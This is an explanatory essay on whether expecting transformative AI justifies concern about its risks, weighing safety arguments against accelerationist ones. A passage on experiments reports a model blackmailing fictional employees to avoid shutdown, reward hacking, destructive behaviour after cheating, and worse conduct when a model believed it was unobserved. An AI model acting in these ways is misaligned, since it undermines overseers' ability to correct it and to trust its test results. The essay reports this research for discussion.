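# Whether expecting transformative AI supports or undercuts concern about its risks

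## The dispute and the terms it uses

Many of the people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity also expect it to change the world more than almost any technology before it, and some of them build it for a living. People disagree about how these expectations bear on the warnings. Some think that anyone who expects such a powerful technology has good reason to worry about it. Others think the warnings come from enthusiasm for AI or a financial stake in it, so the warnings are better evidence about the people who give them than about the technology. Some who share the expectations see them as a reason to build AI faster.

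### A resignation in September 2026

The disagreement is years old, but it reached a far larger audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that Anthropic and its chief rival, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

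Coxon had spent about three years in research at the two companies, but in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he said that only four months of that was at Anthropic. Anthropic's employees don't own their shares until they have stayed six months, so he left with none, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, put his stay at "about six weeks (or at most a few months)", and The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, put it at five months at most. The Daily Wire concluded that he must have joined with the intention of quitting, but a short stay is weak evidence of that. It would fit equally well if he joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and was disappointed.

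The episode was unusual because colleagues who had not resigned agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Many later retellings rounded this to 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he worried about what AI would become once it began to improve itself. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

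Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people almost immediately took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). By 12 September Tenbarge was calling such proclamations a tried-and-true way to build market hype. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made a different criticism, calling the message a "doom loop" that people could easily get caught up in. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's share sale paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. But Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that an estimate of a 10% risk of human extinction seemed not unreasonable. The Next Web's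 *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* collected these responses within the week, by which time the post had passed 150 million views.

The view count is poor evidence for either side. Others had resigned with similar warnings but reached much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributed the difference largely to timing, since the public had already turned against data centres. He also drew on the idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

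### What the terms mean

*Transformative AI* is AI of any kind that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Coxon wrote of coming systems that could "revolutionize any field overnight", which would qualify, whereas a program that helps office workers clear their email would not.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A calculator finds square roots faster than any person, but it is not AGI because it can do hardly anything else. People often use "AGI" and "transformative AI" interchangeably, but a system could be one without being the other. An AGI that cost more to run than the workers it replaced might change little for years, while a system that was good only at scientific research might change a great deal. *Superintelligence*, the word in Coxon's and Hubinger's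 posts, means AI far more capable than any person. Both fear reaching it through *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI designs a better one.

A person's *timelines* are their estimates of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Hinton shortened his in 2023, when he told The New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" in a survey cited in Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The term therefore covers a future in which people survived but permanently lost control of their affairs to machines, but not an attack from which people could rebuild, such as the one Anthropic's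 chief executive Dario Amodei warned of, in which AI agents did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to the internet. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe, in which people either use very powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it.

*P(doom)* is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hubinger's figure, a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, specifies both an outcome and a time frame. Most figures in circulation lack one or the other. Axios listed Hinton at 10% to 20% for extinction, beside Amodei at 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could mean something much milder. Lichtenberg gave the same 10% to 20% for Hinton but attached it to "AI-driven catastrophe". A missing time frame matters as much as an unclear outcome. If the danger were equal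 in every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 1% a year, and a 10% risk over a century about 0.1% a year, so two people who both say 10% could differ tenfold about the risk in the next year.

*Concern*, finally, is the judgement that a risk is large enough to justify action now. A person can be concerned without being afraid or being pessimistic about AI overall. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, wrote to the UN secretary-general and others that the debate ran from fears for "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype". He continued, "Either way, governments must now step in." In that letter, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Jones expressed concern without taking a view on how likely the worst outcome is. Anthropic's spokesperson said that week that AI would bring both enormous benefits and unprecedented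 risks. Someone can believe that and still think the benefits will probably outweigh the risks.

### Three questions in one quarrel

The arguments over Coxon's post run together three questions:

1. Does expecting transformative AI give a reason for concern about it?
2. Does enthusiasm for AI cause the warnings?
3. If it does, are the warnings less credible?

Whether expecting transformative AI gives a reason for concern depends on the technology and on what people could do about it. The argument from "AI will be very powerful" to "AI might end humanity" also needs the premises that such a system might pursue harmful aims, or serve people who do, and that nobody could stop it in time. Critics dispute both premises. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that a large language model, the kind of program behind Claude and ChatGPT, has goals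 only in the sense that a thermostat does. He says researchers ascribe a goal to the model because doing so predicts its output, and then slip into treating that goal as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. Sharp, in *Some of All Fears* (2026), doubts that people would be unable to stop a harmful system. He points out that several people must authorise a nuclear launch and that banks keep backups no network can reach. Whether or not these objections are right, their strength does not depend on whether Coxon had something to gain.

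The question of what causes the warnings is about the people who give them. "Enthusiasm" here covers several different things, and evidence against one may not count against another. Coxon's forfeited shares are evidence against the idea that he wanted to raise Anthropic's value for his own profit, though his OpenAI shares leave a little room for suspicion. They are not evidence against the idea that he was in the grip of a belief, since believers give up money too. This second idea is closer to the explanation given by Newport, a computer scientist, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He guesses that a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology drives the companies towards superintelligence, which in their view of the future "will either heal the world or destroy it". A warning's effect is also easily confused with the reason someone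 gave it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the doomsday talk helps to sell AI "intentional or not". If he is right, the warnings are good for business, but people did not necessarily give them for that reason.

Commentators also disagree about how credible Coxon and Hubinger are. Both work, or worked, very close to the technology, which some count as expertise and others as a source of bias, though it could well be both. The editors at Axios thought it reckless not to take seriously people who see models the public has not seen, though they admitted the warnings were too vague to check. Sharp thinks such deference is "precisely backwards" and would have readers treat the leading AI developers as fringe activists who are sometimes right and often wrong.

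Whether a warning is sincere and whether it is true are separate questions. The Daily Wire called the affair an "op", citing who reposted Coxon within minutes and who funds the reposters, but still said that the concerns should be taken seriously. (The evidence for an op is thin, since groups that already campaign for AI regulation could be expected to offer quick support with or without a plot.) Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, but he rejects what they say. Much of the quarrel went on as though showing that a warning was sincere made it true, or exposing a motive made it false.

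### Who stands where

People in this dispute differ on, among other things, how much they expect from AI and whether they worry about an existential catastrophe. These two beliefs combine into four positions, and the autumn's commentary includes someone who holds each one.

| | Worried about existential catastrophe | Not worried about it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects much from AI** | Hubinger of Anthropic | Sharp |
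| **Expects little from AI** | Ioan Marc Jones | Seymour in Jacobin |

Hubinger's place is clear. Sharp is sure that some form of self-improving AI "will exist soon if it doesn't already", and he tells everyone to relax. Seymour treats both the promised superintelligence and the threatened one as fantasy. The lower left cell is the hardest to fill. Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, sees no evidence that AI is improving itself and mocks decades of failed predictions from technology executives. Yet in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) he calls the existential threat "very real" and names bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. He also denies that the threat is apocalyptic, so he may not mean by "existential" what Hubinger means. His position is still coherent, because an AI could help a few people make a pathogen without being able to outthink all of humanity.

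The table doesn't fit people who worry about the harm AI does today. It puts Seymour under "not worried", although he complains that talk of extinction distracts from real damage already under way. It would put Tenbarge there too, although she lists pollution, disinformation and software that makes fake nude images of real people among the harms the public suffers from AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, had said in June that "the real danger is not in the future", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). All three think AI is dangerous enough to act on, which counts as concern under the definition above. A poll that asked only about extinction would group them with people who want no rules for AI at all.

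Newport does not fit neatly either. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he belongs in the lower row. But he is alarmed by agents that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave to run unsupervised for days. He wants the companies to stop building these and suggests Congress might step in. On that narrow point he and Coxon want much the same thing, for different reasons. Gary Marcus, a researcher and long-standing critic of AI hype, has held a similar middle position for years. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction" that followed it, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported. In June 2026 he said the companies' talk of slowing down came across as "pre-IPO marketing". After Coxon's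 post, he said he took AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone.

The rows also don't separate how much people expect from AI from how soon they expect it. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He had always expected a great deal from AI, but recent progress changed his mind about the pace.

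## The argument that expecting transformative AI is a reason for safety work now

Christiano became more worried when he came to think that AI was advancing faster than he had expected. Many people who work on AI safety, the research and policy that aim to keep AI from doing serious harm, see this as a sensible response to news about a powerful technology. The statistician I. J. Good was already voicing both hope and a warning about powerful AI in the 1960s. The fullest recent statements of this view come from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 ran the American funder Open Philanthropy, and from Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark.

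### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. AI may soon change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nothing guarantees a good outcome.
3. Safety work needs years of lead time.
4. People are doing too little of it.

The conclusion is that more people should do safety work now. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains why Anthropic exists, the company's founders wrote that AI's impact might match that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, "but we aren't confident it will go well". They admitted that building AI might have biased them, and that almost everyone who had made such a claim about their own work had been wrong. They still thought rapid progress more likely than not, mainly because of *scaling laws*, the finding that AI models improve predictably when developers train them with more computing power and data.

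Someone who expects transformative AI already accepts the argument's premise about impact, but the other premises don't follow from it. A person could be certain that AI will transform the world and still not know whether it will be safe, how long safety research takes or how many people are already doing it.

Anthropic gives two reasons to expect danger from AI. The first is that people may be unable to spot the mistakes of systems more capable than themselves, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If such a system pursued the wrong goals, its makers might notice too late. The second is that rapid progress would disrupt employment and the balance of power between countries, and companies or governments in a hurry would take less care over what they built. Karnofsky's 2016 case for making the subject a priority, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*,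 distinguished misuse by authoritarians or terrorists from accidents, in which a system pursues a goal that its programmers specified badly. He thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely because he expected people to take precautions, but he had heard no clear argument that such accidents would be easy to prevent.

The clearest figures on lead time come from Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), which discusses research into what goes on inside AI models. He said he would bet that within 5 to 10 years this research would produce a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models, something like an MRI scan. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the diagnostic method would be ready between 2030 and 2035, at least three years after the AI.

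The claim that the problem is neglected is now the most dated part of the argument. In 2016 Karnofsky found only a few organisations working on it, most of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. He knew of no large private funder focused on it besides Elon Musk. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described thousands of researchers who had devoted their careers to understanding and steering AI. Whether thousands are too few depends on how hard the problem is, so anyone who still claims it is neglected must first say how great the danger is.

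The argument also assumes that the work would help, which the list leaves out. Karnofsky called this tractability, and for a long time it was his biggest reservation. If nobody can reduce a risk, the risk is not a reason to fund research.

### What the expectation adds to the risk

A simple formula shows how much depends on the expectation:

expected loss = P(transformative AI by a date) × P(catastrophe given transformative AI) × size of the loss

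Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will arrive by a certain year from 5% to 50%. The effect on the overall risk of catastrophe depends on the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if such AI arrives.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Overall risk if the conditional risk is 10% | Overall risk if the conditional risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
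| 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.05% |

The overall risk grows tenfold in both columns, but the amounts are very different. If the loss is the lives of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, going from a 5% to a 50% chance of transformative AI adds 360 million expected deaths at a conditional risk of 10%, and 3.6 million at 0.1%. A person who gives transformative AI only a 5% chance but puts the conditional risk at 10% also sees ten times as much overall risk as a person who gives it a 50% chance and puts the conditional risk at 0.1%.

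The chance that transformative AI arrives cannot exceed 100%, so going from 50% to certainty only doubles the overall risk. Estimates of the conditional risk, meaning the risk if transformative AI does arrive, can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Nearly all the disagreement among people who already expect transformative AI, such as Hubinger and Sharp, must therefore be about the conditional risk, and further proof that AI is progressing won't settle it.

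The two probabilities are not independent, though. Early arrival leaves less time to prepare, so news that shortens a person's timelines may also give them reason to raise their estimate of the conditional risk. If that estimate rose from 10% to 20% in the example, the overall risk would end up at 10%. The expectation of transformative AI can also create danger as it spreads. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk about his work at Open Philanthropy, Daniel Dewey drew attention to risks that come from how powerful actors react to the prospect of AGI. Two governments that both expect AGI may race to get it first and take fewer precautions than either would have taken alone.

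Karnofsky put a number on only one of these probabilities, estimating in a companion piece, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this estimate, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. For the rest he relied on comparison, saying he could think of no other development as likely to transform the world on that timescale with so wide a gap between the best and worst outcomes. He judged the stakes high enough to outweigh even a 90% chance that the work would not matter within 20 years. If he had thought the chance of arrival in that period negligible, he would still have funded the work but ranked it lower.

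Karnofsky's estimate and Anthropic's are not independent. He formed his largely in long discussions with three technical advisers, whom he described as close friends, and two of them, Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found Anthropic. He acknowledged that the three were not a representative sample of researchers, and he listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. This shared origin doesn't make the premises false, but it means that the agreement between the two organisations supports them less than it seems to.

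The value of safety work depends on how far it lowers the conditional risk, so it is not the same as the expected loss. A research programme that cut the conditional risk from 10% to 9% would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points if transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and by 0.05 points if it had a 5% chance. The formula also leaves out AI's possible benefits. This omission hardly matters when deciding whether to fund safety research, but it matters a great deal when deciding how fast to build AI, and economists' models of that second choice include both benefits and risks.

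### Why the optimists are afraid

Clark is a former technology journalist who joined OpenAI soon after its founding and later co-founded Anthropic. In October 2025, he published a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" in his newsletter (Clark 2025, *Import AI 431*). He uses "pessimist" for someone who thinks AGI is impossible, and "optimist" for someone who thinks that people can build it, that it is powerful and confusing, and that it may come soon. Neither word refers to whether AGI would be good. Optimism in this sense is almost a precondition of fear, since people have little reason to fear a machine they think cannot exist.

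Clark illustrated another reason for his fear with a video game boat that he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in December 2016. The AI agent steering the boat was supposed to win a race, but its training rewarded it for points. It found a barrel in the middle of the course that gave a high score and circled there indefinitely, bouncing off walls and setting itself on fire, without finishing the race. Clark said there was no difference between that boat and a language model trying to satisfy some confusing measure of helpfulness.

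The boat is good evidence that skilled people can reward the wrong thing, and that a system can go badly wrong without malice. But the comparison goes too far, because the boat had a single goal, and Amodei rejects that as a picture of today's models. In his 2026 essay he describes them as much more psychologically complex, with a wide range of humanlike motivations picked up from human writing. This makes him doubt the particular story in which an AI single-mindedly seeks power, but more worried about behaviour nobody has thought of.

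In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei denied that he was a "doomer" and described what powerful AI might achieve in 5 to 10 years if everything went right, including the defeat of most diseases and an escape from poverty for billions of people. He said he focused on risks partly because they were all that stood between humanity and that future. He also thought he could make more difference there, because market forces would deliver many of the benefits whatever he said, whereas people's actions could greatly change the risks. If that is right, how much someone talks about danger is a poor guide to whether they expect AI to turn out badly. Karnofsky, too, expected AI's effects to be good on balance.

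High hopes also increase the size of the loss in the formula. If AI could cure most diseases, a catastrophe would cost humanity those cures as well as the lives of the people it killed. A person who expected nothing from AI would count only the lives. For Amodei, then, the hope itself is part of the reason for concern. (It is also a reason to count the cost of delay, as people who want to build AI faster point out.)

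People can hold this view without expecting explosive economic growth. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, Clark predicted economic growth of 3–5%, well below the 20–30% that some enthusiasts expect, because the physical world is slow to change. That forecast is compatible with fear of AI, since a system could escape its makers' control or help someone build a weapon long before most businesses had worked out how to use it.

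### What short timelines change

How soon people expect transformative AI affects which safety work they should do and how urgently. With a 20-year horizon, Karnofsky favoured slow investments such as fellowships and academic centres, which would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. Dewey was not certain that growing the field was the right strategy, but thought it at least gave Open Philanthropy something to measure. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, so much of the benefit of that training will come too late if transformative AI arrives in 2028.

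Safety research on existing systems is more likely to be useful if transformative AI arrives soon. Karnofsky once gave weight to the idea that transformative AI would use methods so different from current ones that present technical work would be irrelevant. He gave this idea less weight once he took seriously the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, because the sooner it arrives, the more it will probably have in common with systems researchers can already study.

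Short timelines also make extra time valuable. In 2025 Amodei argued that American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could spend some of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even two years would not close the gap of three or more years implied by his own dates. But he thought partial progress would still help, because each advance lets researchers find more of a model's faults. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most of them by 2027.

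Amodei's views on legislation changed as well. For several years Anthropic had asked mainly for transparency laws requiring AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for something closer to aviation regulation. Independent evaluators would have to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He argued for acting quickly because Congress can take years to pass a law, and in that time AI might go from "an amusing toy" to the country of geniuses.

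Anthropic draws a more controversial conclusion from the same premises, that people who worry about AI should build it. It argued in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety techniques work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles. Researchers without access to the most capable models would therefore miss much of what mattered. The company conceded that its work might speed up a dangerous technology. It said that after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it had prioritized using it for safety research and had released it only when the best public models were closer to it in ability.

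A person can accept the whole case for safety work and still reject this. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, Andy Matuschak complained that it didn't discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all have enormous reasons to accelerate. Anthropic set out three possibilities: existing techniques are already nearly good enough, safety is achievable but hard, or safety is essentially impossible. In the last case, the company promised to gather the evidence and urge the world to stop. Matuschak's complaint matters because this would mean campaigning against its own main product, and the document did not explain what would keep the company willing to do so.

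### Great impact without great danger

Electricity transformed daily life without threatening to end it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can also remain in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Someone who agrees with them can think that enormous change is likely but that the risk if it happens is very small, which makes the overall risk very small as well.

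This argument cannot be refuted on logical grounds, and some of the opposing reasoning gives it too little attention. Amodei asks his readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would want to know whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use it, and what it would do to everyone else's economy. But the people in such a country would have human motives, and critics such as Seymour dispute that AI has anything comparable. Amodei grants that the analogy is imperfect.

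Amodei's better reply draws on experiments. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce machines that seek power, which he considers a vague argument mistaken for a proof, and the claim that AI could no more turn on its makers than a robot vacuum cleaner could. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude in a test that it would be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. In another experiment, they told the model not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by inviting it to cheat on those tasks, so that cheating no longer counted as misbehaviour.

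Critics say that artificial experiments like these trap the model into behaving badly. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. He also doesn't trust tests before release to catch every problem, because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse.

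This is good evidence that developers do not fully control their models, and it makes a conditional risk of zero hard to defend. But it isn't enough to determine whether that risk is 10% or 0.1%. The cheating experiment also gives the other side some support, since the researchers found the fault and corrected it by changing the wording. Amodei thinks that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a real risk but denies that first principles make it probable.

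The evidence on misuse is stronger. Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how AI could endanger banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. Such damage justifies safety work whether or not AI could cause human extinction, though it falls well short of an existential catastrophe.

### Small chances of vast losses

Multiplying probabilities by losses can give absurd results when the loss is large enough. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then counts as 1,000 expected deaths, so removing that chance would take priority over a programme certain to save 900 people. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many think it shows a flaw in the method. Karnofsky is open to this objection because he said he was using expected values and was interested in unlikely events with very large effects.

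The usual reply is that the probabilities here are not tiny. A 10% chance of transformative AI and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe give a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is larger than many risks people insure against. The argument does not depend on counting future generations. Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.005%, comes to 400,000 expected deaths among people now alive, which would justify a good deal of research.

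The reply is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because nobody has measured the conditional risk the way an insurer can measure the risk of a house fire by counting past fires. If a person's evidence can't distinguish a risk of one in 20,000 from one in 20 million, the figure of 400,000 deaths could as easily be 400, and the calculation has added little to their original hunch. The case for the work then rests on a more modest argument, that research costs little compared with the possible harm and would help to show which figure is closer to the truth.

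Amodei also rejects the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is in question. He thinks a credible danger is enough for Anthropic to accept significant burdens itself, but laws also impose burdens on people who doubt the danger and may be right. He would therefore start with limited rules and tighten them as evidence accumulates. This restraint is sensible, but it does not follow from the formula, which leaves out how solid an estimate is and who bears the burden.

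### Work that comes too early

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared efforts to stop AI from turning evil with efforts to prevent overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. Karnofsky quoted the remark in 2016 and replied that he could find no systematic argument for such long timelines. He also listed problems that researchers could already study, such as how to stop a learning system from tampering with its own reward signal to score well without doing its task. But he accepted that transformative AI might be more than a century away and that the work "could easily be futile".

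Ng's comparison looks weaker on timing now than when he made it. Amodei notes that AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI developers, though four years earlier they could hardly write a sensible line. It is harder to judge whether the early safety research was productive. One success is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Anthropic credits this technique with making Constitutional AI possible. But the technique also made models more useful and easier to sell, and in 2023 people in the field were still arguing about whether it had counted as safety research.

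The objection is more persuasive when it concerns laws, and Amodei largely concedes it. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take, so early legislation was likely to create pointless duties and miss the main risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were not listed at all. Laws are also much harder to rewrite than company policies. Karnofsky went further in 2016. He thought that regulating AI would probably do no good and might do harm, and he worried that exaggerating its risks would bring regulation too soon. Amodei asked for binding tests only in 2026, when he judged that the risks were "clearly here".

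## The argument that expecting transformative AI is a reason to build it faster

The binding tests that Amodei wants could hold up a new AI model for months. An *accelerationist*, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, would object that people die waiting for it. The expected-loss formula leaves those deaths out. Accelerationists expect as much from AI as Amodei does, and they think this is why nobody should slow it down.

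### Andreessen's case for speed

The best-known version of this argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who co-founded the browser company Netscape. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he credits human intelligence with nearly everything that separates modern life from mud huts. He argues that AI would add to that intelligence, giving every child an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist a capable assistant, and letting people take on problems that have always defeated them, from curing all diseases to travelling between the stars. He considers AI at least as important as electricity and microchips, and probably more so, and calls its development "a moral obligation". According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023), he told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had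 arrived in Washington.

His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October 2023. In it he called AI "our Philosopher's Stone", as quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, and wrote that medicine was in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). In the most quoted passage, he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them "is a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. His examples of preventable deaths included car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*.

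A second article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI could end. He could reasonably reply to the first point that if the AI that cures diseases is a general system that can do most intellectual work, a pause on general systems also delays the cures. The second point is harder to answer. If blocking an AI that would have saved people is murder, then so is building one that kills them, and we can't choose between the two without estimating how many people AI would save and how many it would kill.

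*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), uses a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to 62 million a year. If AI could have prevented all of them, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.8% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. By this rough estimate, the delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI could have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.08 percentage points.

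Andreessen avoids the comparison by putting the risk of extinction at practically zero. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error" because AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to fight for survival. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific and asks what observation would count against it.

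This is the weakest part of Andreessen's case. The boat Clark described circled and burned without being alive or wanting anything, so a system can do harm without a will to survive. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but only a computer program when describing its dangers. Andreessen's request for testable claims was fair in 2023, but researchers have since run tests such as the blackmail experiment.

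Accelerationists can also argue, without denying the danger, that AI might protect humanity from other threats. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence that shared human aims could help governments avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. If such threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI would remove them, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point to the overall risk of extinction. The delay would make humanity safer only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. Binder (2021) modelled this kind of choice in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

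### Why Bostrom put safety before speed in 2003

Twenty years before Andreessen's manifesto, *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gave a much larger estimate of the loss from delay, based on how many people an advanced civilisation could support with the energy of stars that now goes unused. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

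Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible, including for people who do not exist yet, should "Minimize existential risk!", even though the loss from delay looks like an overwhelming argument for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now will speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If the future would last a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

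A larger potential future isn't by itself a reason to build transformative AI faster, because it increases the losses from delay and from extinction by the same factor. Whether to go faster depends on how small a fraction of that future a delay would use up.

Bostrom recognized in 2003 that this reasoning depended on counting future people. On a *person-affecting* view, an action is good or bad only for people who exist now or will exist regardless of the action, so the lives that extinction would prevent are not a loss to anyone. Extinction is then bad mainly because it would kill everyone alive. Bostrom thought that someone with this view should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive in 2003 could share in an astronomical future only if technology arrived before they died of old age. That person would have to weigh the risk of technology arriving too late against the risk of a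 catastrophe that killed everyone.

### What changed in 2026

Bostrom's 2026 paper weighs the danger of building superintelligence against the danger of not building it. To the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody does. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics often use.

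His first model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would let medicine hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases expected lifespan when

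(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That figure is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years, which depend on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the same calculation would justify a risk of up to 33%, which is still high. In 2003 Bostrom argued only that the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in his readers' lifetimes was too large to dismiss, perhaps 1%. In 2026 he assumes that a successful launch would bring radical life extension.

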